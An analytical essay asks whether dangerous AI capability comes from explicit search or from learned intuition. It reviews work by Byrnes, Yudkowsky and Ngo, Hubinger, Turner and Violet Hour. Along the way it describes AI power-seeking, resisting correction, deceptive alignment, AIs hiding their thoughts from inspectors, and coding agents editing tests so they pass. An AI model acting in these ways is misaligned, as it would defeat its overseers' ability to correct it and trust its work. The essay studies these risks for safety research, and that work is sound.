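# Learned intuition and explicit planning as sources of dangerous AI capability

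## Explicit search, learned intuition and where planning can happen

A chess program can choose its move in two ways. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, tries possible moves, the replies to them, and the answers to those replies. It scores the position at the end of each line of play and chooses the move that holds up best against good defence. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish examines about 70 million positions a second. A neural network can instead choose a move directly from the current position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies such a network, taken from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network passes a description of the board once through 15 layers of computation and outputs a probability for each move.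 Even without an outside program to try out moves, such networks play at about the level of a human master.

The contrast matters for AI risk because many arguments that advanced AI will seek power assume that it will work like Stockfish: it will predict outcomes, search for actions that reach them, and find that power helps. Much of what trained networks do looks more like the glance at the board. *Explicit search* means generating candidate actions at the moment of decision, predicting their results and choosing by comparison. *Learned intuition* means mapping a situation to an action or judgement using what was computed during training. "Intuition" here refers to a kind of computation and implies nothing about conscious experience.

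### Direct and amortized optimization

Both methods solve an optimization problem, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, supplies notation that makes the difference exact. Let $x$ be the situation (the position on the board), $y$ a possible answer (a move), and $f(y;x)$ the cost of giving that answer in that situation (say, the chance of losing). Direct optimization, the technical name for explicit search, solves

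$$y^\star(x) = \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

where "arg min" picks out the $y$ that makes $f$ smallest. The work starts afresh with every new $x$.

Amortized optimization, the technical name for learned intuition, trains a function $\hat{y}_\theta$ that goes straight from the situation to an answer. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the function's adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are its weights, and training chooses them once:

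$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\big[\,L(\hat{y}_\theta(x),\, y^\star(x))\,\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of situations in training, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and the loss $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the best one. The second minimisation is over weights instead of answers, and it is finished before the system encounters the situation in which it has to act. After training, the network handles each new situation with one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

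The vocabulary comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics in which $y$ describes an approximate probability distribution and the aim is to minimize $f$, its divergence from the true one. To amortize a cost is to spread it over time. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), an early use of the term, describes doing computation up front so that later queries are quick. In an example from Amos, a trained model solves a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

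Chess shows how much computation learned intuition can require in advance. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, at 50 milliseconds a move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained networks on the results. A trained network can use what it learned from all that engine time to choose a move in a few forward passes. It could not do this just by looking up stored answers, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data.

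For most tasks, there is no equivalent of Stockfish to copy. *Imitative learning* uses what people did or wrote as a stand-in for the best answer. *Reinforcement learning* doesn't need example answers. The network acts, and training makes actions more likely when they led to reward. Amos's framework covers this too, with a loss that lowers the objective $f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);x)$ for the network's own answers. Developers of language models can choose between the two kinds of optimization for the same objective. Given a program that scores answers for quality, a developer can have the model write a hundred answers to each question and keep the best, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can use the scores as reward in training, after which the model writes one good answer on the first try.

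Amos calls a model fully amortized when it maps a situation to a solution without consulting $f$. The objective shaped the network's weights during training, but the definition doesn't require the network to represent the objective, so a network can reliably play for checkmate without containing anything that scores checkmates. It also can't use extra time within a single forward pass, whereas Stockfish searches deeper when given another minute. In situations unlike those in training, the network's output depends on how the learned mapping generalises, which leads some researchers to expect such systems to be safer than powerful searchers.

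### The spectrum between them

Pure cases are rare. Amos describes semi-amortized models, which start from a learned guess and then improve it by consulting $f$ a set number of times. With gradient descent each improvement is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_y f(y_{t-1};x)$$

where $y_t$ is the answer after $t$ steps, $\nabla_y f$ is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. With no steps, only the learned guess is left. The more steps the model takes, the more of the work happens at the moment of decision.

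Even chess programs called "searchless" differ in how much they search, and in this literature the term means something closer to "hardly any search during play" than to "no search". Among the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained, one outputs a move directly and another scores positions. The program using the second network tries every legal move, scores each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues describe both as playing without explicit search, but comparing the predicted results of every legal move is a search one move deep. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) includes in the same family systems that look at a few continuations to a fixed, shallow depth.

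AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, is nearer the other end. A chess position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means $30^6$ lines, or about 730 million. AlphaZero reduces the number it searches with two kinds of learned judgement, both from one network. As a *policy network*, it proposes moves, each with a probability, and the search focuses on the likelier ones. If the search considered only three moves per position, there would be 729 lines instead of 730 million. As a *value network*, it estimates how good a position is, so the search can stop partway down a line and use the estimate instead of playing the game out. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

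The search also trains the intuition. AlphaZero plays against itself, searching before every move, and then adjusts its weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the value network's prediction of it. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the probabilities that the search assigned to each move, and $\mathbf{p}$ holds those that the policy network assigned without search. The last term, scaled by the constant $c$, keeps the weights small. The middle term performs amortized optimization by training the network to predict directly what the search needed many simulated games to find. The next search then starts from the improved prediction.

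Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured how much learned suggestions improve a search. They used Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges. A tree search that took suggestions from a policy network beat the plain version in 97% of games, even though consulting the network halved its speed. Doubling the plain version's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. So someone who knows only that a system searches knows rather little about where its strength comes from.

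People also seem to be hybrids. Psychologists distinguish model-based control, which evaluates actions by simulating their consequences in an internal model, from model-free control, which repeats actions that were rewarded before. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 subjects play a two-stage game. Each option in the first stage usually led to a particular second screen, where another choice might win money. Suppose a player's first choice leads to the less likely screen, and the player wins there. A model-free player would repeat the first choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based player would switch to the other option because it leads to the winning screen more often. The subjects did some of both, with a median weight of 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

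That split is not very reliable. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) found that fuller instructions made people's choices mainly model-based, and that a purely model-based agent with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free. The balance also shifts with circumstances. In *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), 140 students practised either a version of the task that rewarded planning or one where repetition did nearly as well, and those who had practised the planning version relied somewhat more on planning afterwards. There is also evidence that people reuse earlier reasoning. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) found that people's answers to an easy question predicted their answers to a harder one that contained it, though weakly,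 and only if the easy question came first.

### Where search can happen

An AI system can carry out a search in three places, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can see it.

*External search* runs in a program that calls the network. Examples include AlphaZero's tree search and a script that collects a hundred answers and keeps the best. Programmers wrote the procedure, so they can read it, count the candidates, limit how long it runs or switch it off.

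*Internal search* is search that a network has learned to carry out within its own activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Nobody programs it, so training would have to find it because it lowers the loss. A forward pass cannot loop, so it cannot keep searching until it finds something good, but it could still do as much search as its fixed number of layers allows. Amos describes networks designed to run a set number of optimization steps. An ordinary network could in principle learn to do something similar, or to follow several lines in parallel. From outside, such a network looks the same as one that responds by pattern, because both turn an input into an output in a single pass. Researchers have to examine the activations to tell them apart. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence of learned look-ahead in Leela's networks.

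*Written reasoning*, often called chain of thought, is intermediate text that a language model produces before it acts. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) per forward pass, and each token is added to the input for the next pass. The text therefore serves as memory, and a long text allows far more sequential steps than a single pass has layers. The model can write down an option, work out its consequences, identify a flaw and try another option.

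A language model's written reasoning is hard to classify as learned intuition or explicit search. Each token is an intuitive step, a trained response to the text so far, but the whole text may generate options, predict their results and choose among them, which is explicit search. AlphaZero has a similar structure, since each of its network evaluations is a quick judgement, and it is still considered a search system. But AlphaZero's code guarantees that the comparison decides the move, and nothing guarantees this for a language model. The choice may have been fixed before the first line, so that the text only looks like deliberation, or the text may follow a familiar pattern of argument without comparing any real alternatives. Written reasoning is a search only to the extent that the comparison in it determines the action, and that has to be checked case by case. One way is to change a verdict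 halfway through the text and see whether the action changes.

### Planning, goals and power

An agent plans when it chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about a future outcome that it represents. An agent can plan without searching through alternatives. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast has planned, even if they didn't consider a raincoat. Similarly, a network could represent a checkmate three moves ahead and play the first move because it leads there, without comparing it with other moves. Search can also occur without planning. The statistical problems that gave amortized optimization its name involve a lot of search, but the candidates are descriptions of data, which don't bring about outcomes.

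Neither planning nor search implies lasting goals. AlphaZero looks ahead very well, but its objective doesn't extend beyond the current game. An agent has *consequentialist preferences* if it prefers the same outcomes across contexts, including outcomes beyond the current task. Such an agent could still act mostly from habit, like a lifelong saver who never thinks about the monthly transfer.

*Power-seeking* means gaining or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction beyond what the people in charge have authorised. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. The argument connecting planning with power-seeking is roughly as follows. People want AI systems that reach distant outcomes in unfamiliar circumstances, where stored responses are not enough, so the capable systems will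 be planners. Training will give some of them consequentialist preferences, probably not quite the ones their developers intended. For almost any such preferences, a planner that considers enough options will find plans in which it stays switched on, gathers resources and avoids correction. Those plans will score well even though nobody rewarded them, so the system will carry them out, and if it is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it.

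If the competence of advanced AI is mostly learned intuition, the weak point is the claim that it would discover the usefulness of power, because a system that doesn't compare plans has no occasion to find this out on its own. It might still have learned to seek power from human examples or from reward, much as a chess network can learn to castle without calculating what castling prevents.

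## The case that dangerous capability comes from planning

Some researchers accept that today's AI runs largely on learned intuition, but this does little to reassure them. They expect purely intuitive systems to stay too weak to take over anything. They argue that the feats that would make an AI dangerous, such as running a company for years or founding a new science, require working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and that a system able to do this can also work out how power is useful.

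### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as brains do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies unless someone invents new alignment techniques. Such a system could behave well for as long as good behaviour served its goals. His prediction doesn't cover current language models, which he regards as basically safe.

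An AI that picked its actions at random would never build a successful company. If an AI does build one, something must explain how it found the right actions among a vast number of useless ones, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the system has what amount to desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation of skilled people.

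Byrnes's "consequentialism" includes reinforcement learning as well as explicit search, although reinforcement learning can produce a network that acts in a single pass without comparing options. In a reply to a commenter, Byrnes calls consequentialism the power source behind a family of techniques, not a model of how the finished agent thinks. His distinction is therefore between copying people and selecting for results, which only partly matches the distinction between intuition and search.

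On this account, language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. Byrnes's earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with admittedly made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights would write the correct proof with probability $10^{-50}$. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human text, the probability is 0.1%. Training on ratings of its answers raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. This count slightly overstates the importance of pretraining, because the last 2.5 factors turn a prover that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time.

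Byrnes also thinks imitation can't carry a system far beyond what people have already written. Language models may remain imitators and never reach superintelligence, in which case some other kind of AI will get there through consequentialism. Or someone may find a way to push language models far past human data, which Byrnes thinks would require giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first, but both lead to superintelligence through consequentialism, because AI that could invent and build as whole societies do would be worth so much that somebody will keep trying to make it.

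The last step in the argument is that consequentialism is ruthless unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it. Planning and reinforcement learning algorithms use any available means to maximise an objective. One program that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes argues that the same process turns harmless-sounding aims into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make sure the human is happy, perhaps with drugs, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

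An agent that learns only from reward wouldn't pick up decency from watching people, because it would treat their kindness as one more fact about its surroundings. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines someone with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to write what it sees people write, so kind text produces kind output.

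### The sealed box

Much of this case depends on the claim that learning by imitation has limits, which Byrnes defends with a thought experiment. People in 30,000 BC had the same kind of brain as people today, and their descendants invented science and industry without any training data from outside. Byrnes asks whether millions of language models would make comparable progress if they were sealed in a box, with a virtual world to act in, for the equivalent of thousands of years.

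Byrnes thinks current models could not do it, partly because of where they would keep new knowledge. If they kept it in their context, the text a model reads as it works, they would have to use whole sciences that their weights held nothing about. Byrnes compares this to training a model before linear algebra existed and then teaching it the subject only through its input. Concepts such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors depend on one another, and a hard question may need many of them at once.

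The alternative is to keep updating the weights, which requires some way to decide which new ideas are worth keeping. If the models rely on their own judgment, errors will compound until the system fails. The selection therefore has to depend on whether ideas and plans work. Over centuries, this selection replaces what the models learned from human text, including their niceness.

A commenter asks whether models could imitate the process of inventing things as well as the inventions themselves. Byrnes replies with a hypothetical in which 1,000 people keep diaries while spending a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and beginners' misconceptions about it, but he doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. The commenter also wonders whether people who forgot everything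 after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thinks they would fail even at linear algebra, because absorbing enough of it to add anything takes much longer than an hour.

The point about selection is a good one, because a system that judges its own ideas by how convincing it finds them has nothing to stop it drifting. But feedback can be "grounded in consequences" in very different ways. A system can use a proof checker to select mathematical ideas, or experiments to select physical theories, and neither rewards it for gathering resources. Byrnes answers that such feedback corrects beliefs but doesn't settle what to do, such as which experiment to run or which problem deserves ten years of work. Those choices do need their own standard, but having a standard for choosing experiments is very different from being indifferent to human life. The box also requires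 far more than a system would need to be dangerous, and AI systems have moved at least some way towards meeting that requirement by proving famous open conjectures since Byrnes wrote.

### Why search is thought to be special

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated these questions over several days on Discord. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful. Yudkowsky described the kind of thinking he considered dangerous as a search over inputs to two functions, one that gives the result of an input and one that scores the result. In symbols, the system chooses

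$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a}\; s(r(a))$$

where $r(a)$ is the predicted result of action $a$ and $s$ is the score. This is direct optimization with a score on outcomes in place of a cost. Nothing in the formula refers to what the system did before, or to what people do. If the search considers an action that nobody has ever taken or rewarded, the action wins as long as its predicted result scores highest.

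A small calculation shows what extra computation can do here. Suppose that learned intuition suggests the actions, and that it suggests some harmful shortcut with probability $p$, one in a million. A system that acts on its first idea will almost never take the shortcut. If the system instead draws $n$ independent ideas and keeps the best, the shortcut is among them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

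which is about 63% for a million draws. If the shortcut scores highest, the system takes it every time it turns up, so a very rare lapse has become the usual choice. Plain sampling has limits, and would never find an action with odds of one in $10^{50}$. A search that builds on promising partial plans, as AlphaZero's does, can sometimes reach even those.

Yudkowsky expected the AI that kills people to have a dial that makes it more dangerous. His example was AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which can search more deeply with more computing power. GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, had no such dial, and he described it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Language models have since gained something like a dial, because developers can let them write longer reasoning before they act.

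Ngo suggested a safer kind of planner, one that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and only writes down a plan. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat less dangerous, but argued that anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind by giving it the real world as its hypothetical, without changing anything inside it. He located the danger in "the structure of planning", not in whether the planner cares about reality. He compared a strong search to a time machine that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no feelings about its operators, but if killing them would lead to more paperclips, a good enough search will find that out.

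Yudkowsky doubted that a search could be good enough for science and still miss such facts, because training a system in one skill also gives it related ones. A system trained to drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. Evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and they later used the same brains to build nuclear power plants. Ngo thought the comparison was misleading, because evolution also selected humans for seeking power over their tribes, and nobody needs to train a scientific AI in anything similar. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being much of an agent.

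On this point the two disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky accepted that a system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining shallow patterns with a lot of search. He even listed a nanotechnology designer made of such patterns, with no grasp of the wider world, among the "more plausible advance-specified miracles", though he didn't expect it to happen.

Yudkowsky's own example of a cat complicates the claim that search is what matters. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts many small parts of its brain, which later act as pattern lookups with no obvious search in them. Yudkowsky still called the cat a "baby consequentialist" because it catches the mouse from many different starting points. He said that people's more explicit searching is part of the reason they have spaceships and cats don't. In this account, explicit search helps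 explain the greatest capabilities but isn't necessary for pursuing a result.

### A search that nobody wrote

Training may produce a planner even if the builders didn't want one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that ordinary training produces a network that itself optimizes. Training searches through possible settings of the network's weights, and they call the algorithm that does this the base optimizer. The trained network is usually not an optimizer. For example, training pushes an image classifier towards few errors, but the classifier doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph. If a trained network does run a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

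Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described this definition as very mechanistic, in contrast to ones based on how a system looks from outside.

The worry is that a mesa-optimizer may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. The base optimizer chooses weights $\theta$ to make a training loss $L(\theta)$ small, while a mesa-optimizer with those weights chooses outputs $y$ to make some internal score $g_\theta(y)$ large. Developers write $L$ but not $g_\theta$, which training affects only through the outputs it leads to. If every exit in the training mazes happens to be green, a network that searches for exits and a network that searches for green things receive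 the same reward. They behave differently in a maze with a green wall and a red exit. Making the two objectives match is what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem.

They leave open when training would produce such a network, and treat this as one of the paper's main questions. But because it is possible, the fact that a network answers in one pass doesn't rule out an internal search with a goal nobody chose. The strict definition also excludes some systems that worry Yudkowsky. The cat in his example could fail it, since a cat can catch mice reliably without its brain representing a score for mouse-catching.

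### Is imitation the only alternative?

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay asked why competence must come from imitation or consequentialism. He replied that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, though not superintelligence, and that if another plausible route existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That's a fair reason to bet on these two routes, but it doesn't rule out others.

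Mixtures are a bigger problem for the argument, because developers already apply reinforcement learning to language models that began as imitators. How much the reinforcement learning adds is disputed. *Foom & Doom 2* treats the mixture as a matter of degree. It says pretraining gives a model a lot of behaviour that is nice and stays nice, some that is nice only until betrayal becomes worthwhile, and some that is incoherent or grumpy. Training on ratings removes most of the incoherence but doesn't distinguish between the first two kinds, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, so Byrnes expects the treacherous share to grow. He calls this an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness, and says he doesn't know whether better training could increase competence without reducing trustworthiness. If it could, the second of his two futures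 would no longer lead to ruthlessness.

Byrnes doubts that developers could keep a language model's character intact by repeating character training as it learns, though one commenter puts the odds above 50%. He thinks character training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest words. The further the weights drift from that text, the less reason to expect the promise to have any effect. A separate AI judge with fixed weights wouldn't drift, but a powerful learner would find ways to fool it.

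Another commenter works with coding agents that could pass a test by editing it. The commenter says the agents occasionally do this but mostly solve the problem as intended, even after reinforcement learning. Byrnes answers that human text is full of people pursuing goals, so a language model can pursue goals while still imitating. The problem with this reply is that it could explain almost any good behaviour as imitation.

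He names results that would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning stopped resembling any language and the model still behaved well. He says only "maybe" about a third case, a model that achieves things its pretrained version had almost no chance of producing under any sampling method.

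### Planning without ruthlessness

One commenter objects that a search can stay within its game, as AlphaZero's does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wouldn't have given up a pawn to save humanity, but it also wouldn't have blackmailed its opponent. Byrnes agrees about Deep Blue, but he is concerned about AI that can run companies and invent sciences, which can't be limited to a game. He expects people to build such AI no matter how safe the narrow systems are.

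Someone else proposes that an AI might balance several goals instead of maximising one. Byrnes gives an example with two, staples $S$ and paperclips $P$:

$$U = \log\log S + \log\log P$$

An agent with this utility function divides its time between the two products forever, without benefiting people. So having several goals doesn't protect people unless concern for them is one of those goals. But the reply assumes that the agent already has goals about the whole world, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term consequentialist motivations, at least at the intermediate levels of capability that matter most for safety research. In 2021, Ngo similarly distinguished a system that reasons about consequences to answer a question from one that chooses its answers to bring about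 consequences. Yudkowsky replied that applying the first system to the real world makes it dangerous. That shows how easily someone could misuse or mishandle the system, but not that it would start pursuing lasting goals of its own.

People are the obvious counterexample to the claim that planners are ruthless, because they plan, they built a civilisation, and most of them care about others. Byrnes explains this by arguing that evolution gave humans social instincts, through an unusual reward function that makes kindness and fitting in feel good for their own sake. He thinks AI programmers will have to invent an equivalent, and that nobody yet knows how.

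A commenter offers a less demanding explanation. Early humans had to convince each other that they were good allies, which was easiest for those who really were, so similar pressure on AI might work without any special circuit. Byrnes replies that evolution selected the human reward function, whereas programmers usually write an AI's reward function themselves, and training doesn't change it. He also argues that a clever enough schemer can copy any useful behaviour of an honest agent, so selection for behaviour gives honesty no advantage. The commenter counters that overseers can inspect an AI's internals and test it in ways people can't test their friends. Byrnes expects overseers to find scheming when they inspect the AI, but fears that training against what they find would teach it to hide its thoughts.

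Humans show that a mind can plan without being ruthless. Byrnes concedes that this makes a solution likely to exist, though he cautions that raising a kind planner might take a human body and a human childhood. His conclusion therefore also depends on engineers not finding a substitute for social instincts before someone builds a superintelligence. That is a forecast about research, which can't be inferred from the nature of search.

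## The case that capable agents run mostly on learned intuition

Byrnes holds that a dangerous AI would need abilities beyond what learned intuition can provide. The opposing view is that capable agents, including people, do nearly everything by learned intuition, and that advanced AI will too. If so, the usual arguments about ruthless planners apply to a kind of machine that developers may never build.

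### Why intuition might win

A 2022 version of this case starts with the point that producing a learned answer takes little compute once training is over. Learning also replaces a hard problem with an easier one. Finding the best action in an open-ended setting is often intractable, but engineers are very good at training networks to predict good answers from examples.

Planning works best in board games, where the planner knows the rules, sees the whole board and has only a few dozen moves to consider. Most other settings are harder. A language model that picks each token from a list of 50,000 has $50{,}000^6$, or about $1.6\times10^{28}$, ways to write the next six tokens, compared with 730 million for six moves of chess. When chance is involved, each action can have several outcomes. If part of the situation is hidden, the planner also has to consider every state the world might be in,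 weighted by how likely it is. By 2022 planners were catching up in such settings, but mostly by using learned networks to suggest which actions to examine, as AlphaZero does. The most likely form of advanced AI therefore seemed to be a hybrid that relies mostly on intuition, like a person who acts from habit and plans when a problem is new.

The safety argument turns on what extra computing power does. It lets a planner search further, and nothing ties the plan it finds to anything it did before. A network that learns from examples is aiming at a fixed target, the distribution of answers in its training data:

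$$\hat p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$$

More computing power brings the network's probabilities closer to those in the training data. If the data give almost no probability to dangerous behaviour, a better network should be safer. The remaining danger is misgeneralisation, in which the network gives a dangerous action more probability than the data warrant. Matching the data also limits what the network can do. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, an accurate prediction is whatever a present-day writer would invent.

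If this view is right, sudden jumps in ability are also less likely, because the error of such networks tends to fall as a power of their size, $L(N)\propto N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of weights. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving the error takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many weights. But a system's abilities can still surprise us when its error falls predictably, because small improvements in reliability can make a big difference to what it gets done. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, assuming it can't recover from errors. At 99% per step, it completes the task 37% of the time.

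The last conclusion is that developers can use the dataset to align an agent. Making a powerful planner safe depends almost entirely on writing a safe objective, but developers training a learned mapping can also choose the examples it learns from. They might be able to give the network a rough, human-like sense of what people value without writing it down as a formula.

The 2022 argument came with serious doubts. For some problems, the best way to predict the answer may be to search for it, so training might produce a mesa-optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. The fixed depth of a forward pass makes a powerful mesa-optimizer hard to build, but bigger networks or new designs could change that. Prompting a language model to reason in writing also already seemed to produce basic planning.

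### What reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained on reward need not come to want reward and plan to get it. The opposite assumption is natural, and it makes reinforcement learning seem an obvious problem for the view that capable agents run mostly on learned intuition. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A litter-collecting robot would be a reward optimizer if it would rather have its reward button pressed than have the litter in the bin.

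REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, shows why this isn't automatic. The network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, and training then changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the change. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone want it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" instead.

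Turner's example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Similarly, the computations that led to the robot's reward were about litter. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because that would train it to press buttons and leave the litter on the ground.

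Some people reply that training selects agents for high reward, so it must favour agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the mazes with green exits, an agent that seeks green things does as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Turner's answer is good but not especially comforting, because it doesn't establish which of the things that accompany reward the agent will pursue.

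Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on the same mechanism. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions, formed by past reward and activated by particular contexts. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this produces an influence that favours friendship in relevant contexts. An AI that learned this way would have many such influences and perhaps no single goal behind them.

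Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero supports Gwern's objection, because its search chooses moves by their predicted effect on the game's result, which is also its reward.

Turner's 2022 analysis also left out pretrained language models. These models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward that a robot starting with random weights wouldn't have. For this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce it. Coding agents that cheat on tests aren't conclusive evidence of reward-seeking, because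 an agent could learn to pass tests by any means without pursuing the reward that follows.

### Goals without a lasting aim

Even an agent made of learned habits can seem to want things. In *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, the pseudonymous writer Violet Hour (2024) distinguishes having goals in this everyday sense from having the kind that would motivate a takeover.

Suppose an experimenter trains a rat to take three steps to a lever and press it for food when a note sounds. The experimenter then moves the rat six steps from the lever and sounds the note again. If the rat takes three steps and paws the air, it has learned a routine. If it takes six steps and presses the lever, the best way to predict its behavior is to assume that it's after the food.

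A system has *internal coherence* in some setting if its parts work towards one goal, so that knowing the goal helps predict what the system will do. It has *behavioural flexibility* if it can still reach its goal when obstacles get in the way, like a rat that finds a way round a barrier to reach a lever. A system can have one without the other. A cactus is coherent in growing spines that deter animals, but it is inflexible because it grows them even in a greenhouse with no animals to deter. A system could also be very good at getting round obstacles but lack coherence because its goals kept changing.

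Developers want language-model agents to have both properties. A useful agent works towards what the user asked for and tries something else when its code fails to run. So it has goals in a perfectly good sense, and can do some planning. According to Violet Hour, takeover stories need two further assumptions:

- **The Preference Assumption:** by default, training gives an AI consequentialist preferences, which here means ones that hold across contexts and reach beyond the current training episode.
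- **The Planning Assumption:** by default, training leads an AI to plan for the outcomes that score highest on those preferences.

It is easy to slide from flexible behaviour to the Preference Assumption, because the two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Let $i$ stand for an episode and $O$ for an outcome. Flexible behaviour supports the first of these claims, but the Preference Assumption needs the second:

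$$\forall i\;\exists O:\ \text{the AI pursues } O \text{ in episode } i$$

$$\exists O\;\forall i:\ \text{the AI pursues } O \text{ in episode } i$$

A taxi driver can have a destination on every trip without always trying to reach the same place. Likewise, an assistant might set reminders to get a user to a meeting next Thursday, an outcome beyond the conversation. If its next task is a scientific question, the meeting plays no part. The goal came from the prompt, so the weights don't have to encode a general preference for punctual meetings.

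Deceptive alignment, the first of the two takeover stories, is the possibility that an AI behaves well in training only as a strategy for achieving a long-term goal its developers didn't intend. The story depends on the Preference Assumption, since the AI must have a goal that lasts from training into deployment. It also depends on the Planning Assumption, since the AI must behave well because doing so serves that goal.

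Evan Hubinger, who has made the most detailed case for deceptive alignment, argues that "achieve X" is simpler for a network to represent than "achieve X, but only within this task", and that training favours simplicity. Violet Hour replies that a deceiver needs machinery that an obedient assistant doesn't, including a lasting goal and a way to tell whether a takeover would succeed. Hubinger also argues that countless long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, but very few amount to valuing what people value. Pope parodies this argument by supposing that image generators secretly draw a llama in their early layers and erase it later. There are countless possible llamas, but nobody takes that as evidence that the generators draw them. Counting possible goals is useful only if there's already reason to expect a goal of that kind.

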